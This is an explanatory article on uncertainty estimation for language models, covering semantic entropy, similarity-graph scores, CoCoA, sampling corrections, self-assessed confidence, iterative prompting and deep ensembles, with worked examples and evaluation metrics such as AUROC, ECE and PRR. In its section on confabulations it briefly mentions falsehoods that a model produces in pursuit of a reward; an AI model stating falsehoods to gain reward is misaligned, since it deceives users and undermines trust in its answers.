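# Uncertainty estimates for language models beyond entropy: ensembles, disagreement, Bayesian methods and probes

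## What an uncertainty score measures and what it is used for

A large language model's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. Uncertainty quantification, a branch of machine learning, tries to give each prediction a number for how far a user should trust it. For a language model, an uncertainty estimator gives each question or answer a score that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. A system built around the model can use the score to decide whether to show the answer, withhold it, look for evidence or pass the question to a person.

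Many common uncertainty scores derive from entropy, which measures how widely a probability distribution is spread. These scores can miss errors because a model can be wrong even when its probabilities are hardly spread. To address this, some researchers measure one model's repeated answers more finely or compare the answers of different models, while others treat the model's weights as uncertain or train a small classifier to recognise errors. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* that there is no agreed formal definition of uncertainty for generated text. It therefore helps to start from the quantities that a model computes.

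### From token probabilities to entropy

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or word pieces, often three or four characters long. At each step the network computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. The system picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication. If $x$ is the question and the answer $y$ consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, the sequence probability is

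$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a sequence probability of 0.36. Reverse the sign and you have the simplest uncertainty score there is.

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which are below one, so long answers get a low probability however good they are. At 0.9 per token, an answer of five tokens has a probability of 0.59 and one of twenty tokens has 0.12. The usual fix is length normalisation, which replaces the product with the average log-probability per token. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) used it to compare translations and speech transcripts of different lengths.

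Sequence probability takes account only of the tokens that the model wrote. Token entropy brings in the alternatives at each step:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v) \ln p_t(v),$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$ and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens share it equally. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

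Ideally, one would measure the entropy over complete answers, but computing it exactly is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token answers, and each would have to be evaluated separately. Malinin and Gales therefore estimated the entropy from a limited number of candidate answers. The simplest version samples answers from the model and averages their negative log-probabilities. In question answering, this estimate has the flaw of counting different wordings of the same answer as different answers. A model that divides its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" gets a high entropy even though all three strings give the same answer.

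### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is the entropy of a model's sampled answers, grouped by meaning rather than wording. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gave it the following form.

The researchers first sample ten answers to the same question from the same model, using different random seeds. They use a temperature of 1, which does not sharpen the model's token probabilities, but their settings exclude the least probable tokens. They also sample one answer at a temperature of 0.1, so that it stays close to the most probable tokens. They treat this as the model's best answer and mark it right or wrong.

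The algorithm then groups answers that entail each other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true too. A language model tests for entailment. Farquhar and colleagues tried both DeBERTa, a fairly small model trained to recognise entailment, and general-purpose chat models, and settled on GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers. The test includes the question because "Paris" entails nothing by itself, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "Paris is the capital of France". The algorithm compares each new answer with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

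Finally one adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the totals so that they sum to one, and computes

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{i} P(C_i \mid x) \ln P(C_i \mid x),$$

where $C_i$ is the $i$-th group of answers. The token probabilities here are length-normalised, a step for which Farquhar and colleagues concede there is little theoretical justification. A discrete version does without token probabilities altogether and takes $P(C_i \mid x)$ to be the share of samples in the group. It performed about as well, and it works on models that return nothing but text.

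Suppose that a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, and that seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}.$$

For ten samples, semantic entropy ranges from 0 nats, when all share one meaning, to $\ln 10$, about 2.30, when no two agree. If the model answers Sydney all ten times, there is one group with a share of 1, and because the logarithm of 1 is 0, the semantic entropy is 0. Ten correct answers would also score 0, which is why errors that a model repeats on every sample are a separate problem. The score of 0.80 doesn't depend on which group is right either, and would be the same with seven answers for Sydney and two for Canberra.

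Semantic entropy is a property of the question. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a score for one particular answer. In the example, the semantic entropy is 0.80 nats for all three cities, but Canberra has a share of 0.7 among the samples and Melbourne only 0.1. The paper also sorts estimators by the access they need: black-box methods use only the text, grey-box methods also use token probabilities, and white-box methods use the network's internal activations.

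Grouping answers by meaning can overstate uncertainty. A model was asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The algorithm put these answers into separate groups because the year does not entail the day, so a correct answer received a high uncertainty score.

Paragraphs need extra steps, because a resampled biography may simply mention different facts in a different order. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 split each text into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then generated new answers to those questions, and the claim's score was the average semantic entropy across its questions. Their test set had 150 claims about 21 people, 45 of them false.

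Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They excluded answers that are consistently wrong because the training data contained a misconception, falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. In their view, these errors have different causes, and grouping them all together as hallucination is unhelpful. The experiments could not separate confabulations from these other errors, because the labels recorded only whether an answer was wrong. Consistent errors therefore counted against the method, and Farquhar and colleagues read their results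 as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations.

### Kinds of hallucination error

In the broad sense, a hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the supplied text does not support. Which of these a study measures depends on what it checks the answers against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering would call it true. They propose that every study specify its reference and a rule for conflicts between sources, and count an answer as a hallucination if at least one of the answer's claims is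 false according to that reference.

The most familiar kind of error is a false statement about the world. For example, a model might name Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. Researchers measure such errors with trivia datasets, comparing the model's reply with a stored reference answer.

In summaries and in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question, a true statement can be an error if the supplied text doesn't support it. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A model that reads it and answers "Paris" is factually correct but contradicts the document. For this kind of error, Agnimo and colleagues use RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators mark every stretch of a response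 that conflicts with the source or lacks support in it. Agnimo and colleagues treat any response with a marked stretch as an error.

A model may also treat something that does not exist as real. Bang and colleagues measured how often models do this with a test called NonExistentRefusal, which uses invented names such as *Penapis lusitanica*, an animal, and Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore. Since no description of these things can be correct, a model should decline to answer or say that the thing is unknown. The test measures failure to abstain, as Agnimo and colleagues note, and does not directly identify the fabricated statements.

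Papers use the word "hallucination" quite differently. Bang and colleagues define *intrinsic* hallucination as inconsistency with the input and *extrinsic* hallucination as inconsistency with the training data, and they don't count factual error alone as hallucination. If a model's training data end in September 2023 and it names the Tokyo games as the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but consistent with its training data, so by this definition it is not a hallucination. Kang and colleagues do count false statements about the world, which they call factuality hallucinations, as well as "faithfulness" hallucinations, which depart from the prompt or the context. Two papers can therefore both report results on "hallucination" without covering any of the same types of error.

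### Two sources of uncertainty

A model's answers may vary because of the question or because of the model. Uncertainty that comes from the question is called aleatoric. It arises when the question is ambiguous, the outcome depends on chance or several answers are correct, and more knowledge would not remove it. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "What is the capital of this country?", which even a perfect model could not answer without being told which country.

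Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know, and more data or a better model could remove it. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o mini answered 6 when asked for the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2. The correct digit is 5, and the question is unambiguous.

Kang and colleagues link hallucination to epistemic uncertainty, but semantic entropy responds to both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. If a model is asked to name a river in France, ten samples might name ten different French rivers. Semantic entropy would then be 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples, even though every answer is correct. Farquhar and colleagues state that their analysis does not distinguish the two sources of uncertainty. A formula can separate them, but it requires several models or several settings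 of one model's weights.

### How researchers grade a score

Researchers test an uncertainty score by marking each answer right or wrong and measuring how well the score tracks those marks, because no dataset contains the "true" uncertainty of an answer.

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.1, five of the six pairs of a wrong and a right answer are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.83. Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models of up to 70 billion parameters on five datasets. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, which means it put about one pair in five in the wrong order.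 This was clearly better than plain entropy, at 0.691, and P(True), at 0.698. P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. It also does not reflect how common errors are, which affects how useful the flags are to users. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the system flags 500 answers, of which 400 are errors. If only 50 are wrong, it flags 40 errors and 190 right answers, but the AUROC is the same. Some papers therefore also report AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which does change with the share of errors.

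How well an uncertainty score appears to perform also depends on how the answers are marked. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight uncertainty scores with seven marking methods, on four datasets and four models, and found that changing the marking method changed the ranking of the scores. Random marking errors only pull AUROC towards 0.5, but errors that correlate with an uncertainty score are worse because they can make it look better than it is. For example, ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, in its usual form tends to favour short answers. Sequence probability also favours short answers, so the two agree for a reason unrelated to correctness. Answer length alone did fairly well as an uncertainty score under word-overlap marking but came last when another language model marked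 the answers. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), deliberately choosing a marking method that favoured answer length raised how often length ranked among the three best scores from 31% to 56%.

Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. A confidence of 0.9 is calibrated if nine in ten of the answers that carry it are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size:

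$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N} \left| acc(m) - conf(m) \right|,$$

with $n_m$ the number of answers in bin $m$. An entropy in nats is not a probability, so ECE does not apply to it until someone has fitted a mapping from scores to probabilities, typically on labelled answers.

A score can have a low ECE and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives the example of a dataset in which 60% of items belong to one class, so that assigning every item a 60% probability of belonging to that class gives perfect calibration. Similarly, if a model is right 60% of the time and every answer gets a confidence of 60%, the ECE is zero but the AUROC is 0.5, because all the answers have the same score. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice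 knowledge test, changed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins, because the model's stated confidences clustered on a few values such as 95 and 100. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, is harder to game because it reaches its minimum only when the probabilities match the true frequencies, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains.

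Neither AUROC nor ECE describes what happens when a system declines to answer. For that there is the risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, and moving the threshold from strict to lax traces the curve. Both numbers are necessary. On short factual questions in HalluLens, Llama-3.1-405B was wrong in 27% of its attempts and GPT-4o in 45%, which looks like a win for Llama. But Llama declined 57% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%, so GPT-4o gave more correct answers overall, 53% against 32%. (These were the models' own refusals, with no external score at work.)

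The curve treats every error as equally bad. It also shows what each threshold would have achieved on answers already marked, whereas a working system has to set its threshold in advance. Reducing the curve to an area loses more information. Farquhar and colleagues report the area under the mirror-image curve, which plots accuracy against the share of questions kept. On the GPT-4 biographies, semantic entropy had a larger area than P(True), but P(True) was narrowly more accurate once the system rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims. Someone who planned to reject that many claims would therefore have chosen the slightly less accurate method if they had looked only at the area.

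The prediction–rejection ratio, PRR, puts such areas on a common scale:

$$PRR = \frac{A_{score} - A_{random}}{A_{oracle} - A_{random}}.$$

Each $A$ is the area under a curve of average answer quality against the share of answers rejected. The oracle is an ideal score that rejects the worst answers first. A PRR of 1 means the uncertainty score matches the oracle, 0 means it is no better than rejecting at random, and a negative value means it is worse than random. Unlike AUROC, PRR can use graded answer quality instead of right-or-wrong labels.

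Because PRR is normalised, it does not show the model's own error rate. A PRR of 0.5 corresponds to an average accuracy over all rejection rates of about 0.89 for a model that is right 80% of the time, but 0.67 for one that is right half the time. Papers also differ in how much of the curve they use. Agnimo and colleagues use all of it, while *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops at 50% rejection, on the ground that few applications could tolerate rejecting more, so PRR values from the two are not directly comparable.

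### What a system can do with a score

A rule that uses an uncertainty score to choose an action is a form of uncertainty-aware control. In the simplest case it has one threshold and two outcomes, answer or abstain. The literature names a wider set of actions:

- Answer as usual.
- Answer, but warn the user that the reply may be unreliable.
- Abstain.
- Retrieve evidence from a search engine or a document store and answer again with the evidence in view.
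- Sample again, or have the model revise its draft.
- Send the answer to a separate verification step.
- Hand the question over to a stronger model or to a person.

Farquhar and colleagues intended uncertainty scores to be used for abstention, warnings and retrieval. Shorinwa and colleagues mention a robot that asks a human for guidance when the language model directing it is unsure. *ReDAct* (2026) studies agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. It pairs smaller models such as Llama-3.3-70B with larger ones such as Qwen3-235B and uses uncertainty to decide when the smaller model should defer to the larger one.

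Abstaining at a fixed coverage requires only that the score rank the questions well by risk of error, whereas a rule such as "hand over whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%" requires calibrated probabilities. A score computed from ten sampled answers is available only after the system has generated all ten. The right thresholds depend on how bad a wrong answer is compared with refusing, searching or taking up a person's time.

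## The case for measuring one model's answers better

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and uses only the sizes of the groups. It ignores how close two groups are in meaning, which answer the user will see and how many other meanings the model might have produced. Researchers who favour single-model methods argue that better measurement can recover much of this information. These methods don't need a second model to answer the question or training on labelled errors, although many use a small entailment model to compare texts. Many also need only text, which matters because commercial services often withhold token probabilities and activations.

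The choice of measure can matter a lot. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, sampled ten answers per question from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on six question-answering datasets. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.736, below the 0.763 of sequence probability, which needs no samples. But a score that measured how far ten samples differed from the answer the model gave reached 0.836.

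### Similarity instead of groups

For the question about BSkyB's digital service, semantic entropy put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups. Suppose a model gives the four answers below. An entailment model estimates the probability that one answer entails another, and each entry averages the two directions. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so that pair gets an intermediate value, here 0.6.

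| | 1998 | In 1998 | 1 October 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1998** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| **In 1998** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| **1 October 1998** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| **1999** | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

One can read the table as a graph whose nodes are answers and whose edges carry the similarities. A node's degree is the sum of its row. The degree score is the average dissimilarity over all pairs:

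$$U_{deg} = \frac{1}{M^2} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} (1 - s_{ij}),$$

where $M$ is the number of answers and $s_{ij}$ the similarity of answers $i$ and $j$. The rows sum to 2.6, 2.6, 2.2 and 1.0, which makes 8.4, so the score is $(16 - 8.4)/16 = 0.475$. If the third answer were "2003" and matched nothing else, the total would be 6 and the score 0.625. Discrete semantic entropy is 1.04 nats in both cases, because both have one group of two answers and two groups of one.

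Eccentricity uses the same similarity matrix, $S$, to give each answer coordinates, and its score is the average distance of the answers from their centre. The coordinates come from the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of the normalised graph Laplacian, $L = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $S$. Answers that support each other end up close together. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ also give a soft count of meanings, the sum of $\max(0, 1 - \lambda_i)$. For the table above, this count is 2.22, which is between the two meanings counted if the date and the year are merged and the three counted if they are kept separate.

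Kernel language entropy applies the same idea to entropy. It gives entailment between two answers full weight and a neutral relation half weight, builds a graph from these weights, and computes how heat would spread along the edges in a fixed time. This produces a matrix called a heat kernel. The method rescales the matrix so that its diagonal sums to one, then takes the entropy of its eigenvalues, $-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$. If answers in the same group counted as identical and answers in different groups as unrelated, the eigenvalues would be each group's share of the answers, and the result would be the discrete semantic entropy.

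As a shortcut, we can skip the heat step and divide the table by four. The eigenvalues are then 0.62, 0.25, 0.13 and 0, and the entropy is 0.91 nats. This falls between the two possible values of semantic entropy, which are 0.56 nats if the date is merged into the year and 1.04 nats if it is kept separate.

The measured gains are small. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 text-only methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. The open-ended questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and CoQA (conversations about a passage). Wang and Zhang evaluated 500 questions per dataset, sampled five answers to each at temperature 1, and had GPT-5.1 mark the answers against references. Averaged over the twelve combinations of model and dataset, the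 AUROC was 0.782 for degree, 0.781 for kernel language entropy, 0.772 for eccentricity and 0.761 for semantic entropy. The ranking also varied, with semantic entropy slightly ahead of degree on TriviaQA with DeepSeek-V3.2.

Entailment worked better than general text similarity. A score that averaged the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings (vectors that lie close together for related texts) reached only 0.765. Wang and Zhang suggest that two answers can have similar embeddings and still conflict on a name or a date.

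### Scoring the answer that the user sees

Semantic entropy and the degree score both describe the question. If the system shows one answer, it makes sense to measure how well the samples support that answer. Fadeeva and colleagues call the average of $1 - s$ between the shown answer and the samples its dissimilarity. In the table, "1998" has a dissimilarity of $(0 + 0 + 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.35$ and "1999" has 0.75. Dissimilarity is the score that reached 0.836 on Gemma 3 4B, and Fadeeva and colleagues attribute its lead over semantic entropy to the fact that it scores the shown answer rather than the question.

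CoCoA, a method by Vashurin and colleagues, adds the probability that the model gave to the shown answer $y^*$:

$$U_{CoCoA} = -\ln P(y^* \mid x) \times \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \bigl(1 - s(y_i, y^*)\bigr).$$

If two answers both have a dissimilarity of 0.35, but the model gave one a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, their CoCoA scores are 0.08 and 0.56. A second version of the score divides the log-probability by the answer's length.

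On the base version of Gemma 3 4B, which has had no training to follow instructions, length-normalised CoCoA and dissimilarity alone performed about equally, at 0.835 and 0.836. The combination helped more on the instruction-tuned version, where agreement between samples was a poor signal. There, the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR) was 0.206 for dissimilarity, 0.292 for sequence probability and 0.314 for CoCoA without length normalisation. However, if every sample agrees with the shown answer, the second factor in CoCoA's product is zero, and so is the score, however improbable the answer was. Errors that a model repeats on every sample therefore get the lowest possible score.

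### Meanings that the sample missed

Ten samples may not include every meaning that a model could produce, so entropy computed from their shares tends to be too low. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from a limited number of sightings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow their solution. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage is

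$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $f_1$ the number of meanings that occurred exactly once. (Coverage in this sense has nothing to do with the share of questions that a system answers.) If seven of ten answers are Canberra, two Sydney and one Melbourne, then $f_1 = 1$ and the estimated coverage is 0.9. Dividing the three observed meanings by 0.9 gives an estimate of 3.3 meanings in all.

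The corrected entropy multiplies each group's share by the coverage, then divides the group's term by the probability that ten samples would include that meaning, so rare meanings count for more. In the Canberra example, the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.00 nats.

Good–Turing fails when all ten answers differ, because the estimated coverage is then zero. McCabe and colleagues use the soft count of meanings from the similarity graph in that case, and the larger of the two estimates otherwise. They tested the correction on four models of 3.8 to 9 billion parameters, treating the semantic entropy of 100 samples as the true value. With ten samples from Llama-3.1-8B, the correction reduced the mean squared error from 0.72 to 0.45 on HotpotQA and from 1.81 to 0.78 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions.

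A more accurate entropy estimate does not necessarily detect errors better. In the 2025 preprint, the estimated number of meanings alone detected wrong answers better than the corrected entropy. In the 2026 conference version, McCabe and colleagues report that two such estimates, including their own, did as well as or better than many leading alternatives. If all ten answers agree, the corrected entropy stays at or near zero.

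When token probabilities are available, one can directly measure how much of the model's probability the sampled answers miss. In *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking whose coronation William Walton's march "Crown Imperial" was written for. The sampled answers account for 80% of the model's probability in one scenario and only 40% in another. Semantic entropy is the same in both because it rescales the observed probabilities to sum to one. Their method keeps the missing probability and spreads it evenly over all possible meanings, including a category for meanings not yet seen. The resulting entropy is 1.83 bits in the first scenario and 2.20 bits in the second (a bit is 0.69 nats). They report better results than seven earlier scores on short answers, using five samples per question.

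Random sampling often repeats short answers. When Gemma 3 4B answered TriviaQA questions in two to four tokens, roughly 30 to 50% of the ten samples repeated an earlier one word for word. Beam search avoids this by keeping the $M$ most probable partial answers at each step, extending them and again keeping the best $M$, so all the final answers are different strings. Fadeeva and colleagues weight each answer by its probability before computing the dissimilarity. In their example, the model is asked for the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. Five random samples all give Canberra, which is wrong, and suggest complete certainty. Beam search also finds Melbourne, the correct answer, with a probability of 0.07, compared with 0.90 for Canberra.

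Random sampling produces a different estimate each time, while beam search has no such variance but ignores every answer outside the beam. The beam estimate has the lower expected squared error if

$$(1 - m) \, \delta < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}},$$

where $m$ is the total probability of the answers in the beam, $\delta$ is the gap in average dissimilarity between answers inside and outside it, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the dissimilarity under random sampling. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that with ten answers it is enough for $m$ to exceed 0.842, which happened on 22.7% of TriviaQA questions. But they get this figure by inserting the largest possible value of $\sigma$, and when the samples vary less, random sampling is more accurate too. A threshold that holds for every distribution is $M/(M+1)$, or 0.91 for ten answers, because the gap $\delta$ itself forces some variance.

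Beam search helped well beyond the cases that the theory covers. It raised the AUROC of dissimilarity on Gemma 3 4B from 0.836 to 0.848 and raised the average PRR for all six models tested. About five candidates gave most of the benefit. The benefit was negligible for answers of seven tokens or more, where random samples rarely repeat each other. Beam search sometimes did worse even on short answers. On TriviaQA with the instruction-tuned Gemma, for example, PRR fell from 0.549 to 0.413. Beam search also needs token probabilities, so it does not work through an interface that returns only text.

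### The model's assessment of its own answer

Unlike these scores, P(True) comes from asking the model whether its answer is right. How well it works depends heavily on the model. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustered Self-Assessment* that on TriviaQA, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.890 with Qwen2.5-32B, slightly above sequence probability at 0.883. With Gemma-3-12B, it reached only 0.737, against 0.878 for sequence probability.

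One weakness of P(True) is that the model assesses a single answer with nothing to compare it with. Cao and colleagues sample more answers, group those with compatible meanings and turn the groups into a multiple-choice question, plus a "None of the above" option. The confidence score is the probability that the model gives to the letter of its original answer. With eight extra samples, Qwen2.5-32B reached 0.940 on TriviaQA and 0.850 on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions from Google searches. Without grouping, each sample became a separate option and the figures dropped to 0.874 and 0.741, because options with the same meaning split the probability.

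The method also worked on a different kind of error, summaries that are unfaithful to their source. On XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries, GPT-4.1 judged whether each summary was faithful to the article. With Qwen2.5-32B, the multiple-choice score reached 0.797 and semantic entropy reached 0.697, while sequence probability, at 0.493, did no better than chance.

Stated confidence doesn't require token probabilities, because the model writes a number along with its answer. The simplest version is badly overconfident. In Wang and Zhang's tests, Qwen3-4B was right on 26% of HotpotQA questions, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.64. Asking for several candidate answers with probabilities that sum to one, including "None of the above", reduced the calibration error to 0.20. Across all models and open-ended datasets, this change raised the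 average AUROC from 0.722 to 0.771. Converting expressions such as "I am not very sure" into numbers did worse than both methods, with an average AUROC of 0.698.

Another method, SteerConf, varies the prompt. It gives the model the same question with instructions that range from cautious to confident, then multiplies the average stated confidence by two measures of how stable the confidence and the answer were. Its average AUROC of 0.826 was the highest in the comparison for open-ended questions. However, the most cautious instruction affected GPT-5-mini so strongly that its calibration error on CoQA reached 0.44, although it answered 96% of those questions correctly.

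### Feeding an earlier answer back

In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2024) try to separate cases where a model's answers vary because it lacks knowledge from cases where the question has several correct answers. In their method, iterative prompting, they put a question to the model, insert its reply into the prompt as one possible answer and repeat the question. If the model has learned the names of many French rivers, adding "the Loire" to the prompt should not change which river it would name. If it has not learned a fact, an answer in the prompt may make it more likely to repeat that answer.

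The argument assumes that under the true distribution of answers, one answer carries no information about the next. Let $Q$ be the model's joint distribution over two successive answers, with $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ the distributions of each answer taken separately, and let $P_1 P_2$ be the true distribution, a product because the answers are independent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, written $KL$, measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. It splits up as

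$$KL(Q \,\|\, P_1 P_2) = I(Q) + KL(Q_1 \,\|\, P_1) + KL(Q_2 \,\|\, P_2),$$

where $I(Q)$ is the mutual information, the amount that one answer reveals about the other. The left side is the model's distance from the truth, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues take as its epistemic uncertainty. Since the last two terms cannot be negative, $I(Q)$ is a lower bound on it, and one can estimate it without knowing the truth.

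Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability, so the entropy of its first answer is 0.69 nats. If it still gives them with equal probability after being shown either one, the mutual information between its first and second answers is 0. If it repeats the answer it was shown 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.37 nats.

The gains over entropy-based scores appeared mainly on questions with several correct answers, where entropy can be high even when the model is right. Low mutual information does not guarantee that an answer is correct, because the two terms that the bound leaves out can be large. A model that gives the same wrong answer whatever the prompt contains has a mutual information of 0.

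### Results at equal sampling cost

Wang and Zhang's evaluation allows a fairly direct comparison of how much computation the scores require. The multiple-choice results come from TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions. A dash means they did not test that score on TruthfulQA.

| Score | Responses per question | AUROC, open-ended | AUROC, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
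| Stated confidence in one answer | 1 | 0.722 | 0.758 |
| Stated probabilities for several candidates | 1 | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 samples and the answer | 0.761 | 0.692 |
| Kernel language entropy | 5 samples and the answer | 0.781 | – |
| Degree | 5 samples and the answer | 0.782 | – |
| Stated confidence in one answer, averaged | 5 | 0.808 | 0.809 |
| Stated probabilities for several candidates, averaged | 5 | 0.825 | 0.844 |

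With five samples, comparing the answers better raises AUROC by about two points over semantic entropy, and asking the model to weigh several candidates raises it by about six. A single response with stated probabilities matches semantic entropy computed from five samples. Methods that average stated confidence also choose the answer, so the methods did not all score exactly the same answers, but their average accuracy differed by only about one percentage point.

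More samples help some scores more than others. Wang and Zhang found that scores based on agreement between answers generally improved with more samples, while stated confidence fluctuated without steadily improving. In Cao and colleagues' tests with Qwen2.5-32B on Natural Questions, the performance of semantic entropy rose from 0.735 with two extra samples to 0.812 with sixteen, and that of the soft count of meanings from the similarity graph rose from 0.768 to 0.818. Their multiple-choice score was already at 0.840 with two. On TriviaQA, neither semantic entropy nor the soft count matched sequence probability, which needs no extra samples, even when they used sixteen.

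The number of responses doesn't capture all the computation a method needs. A response that lists several candidates is longer than a bare answer, and comparing ten samples in both directions takes 90 entailment checks, though a much smaller model does them. Even so, advocates of single-model methods can claim that about five responses from one model are enough to detect errors clearly better than semantic entropy does, without labels or access to the model's internals. They can't yet name one score that is best everywhere, because the leading method in Wang and Zhang's results changed with the model, the dataset and whether methods were judged by AUROC or calibration.

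## The case for comparing different models

If a model gives the same wrong answer on every sample, comparing the samples doesn't reveal the error. A second model may disagree with the first, by giving either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Researchers who favour cross-model disagreement therefore treat the choice of model as a separate source of uncertainty.

### Deep ensembles and mutual information

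The idea is older than today's large language models. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained the same kind of network several times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples, and averaged the predicted probabilities. With five networks instead of one, the error rate on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. They also trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters, which none could classify correctly. The entropy of the averaged prediction rose as they added networks. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

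The entropy of an averaged prediction has two parts. Let $p_m(y)$ be the probability that model $m$ gives to answer $y$, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average over $M$ models. Then

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} KL(p_m \,\|\, \bar{p}).$$

To see why, write out the divergence as

$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m} KL(p_m \,\|\, \bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m} \sum_{y} p_m(y) \ln p_m(y) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m} \sum_{y} p_m(y) \ln \bar{p}(y).$$

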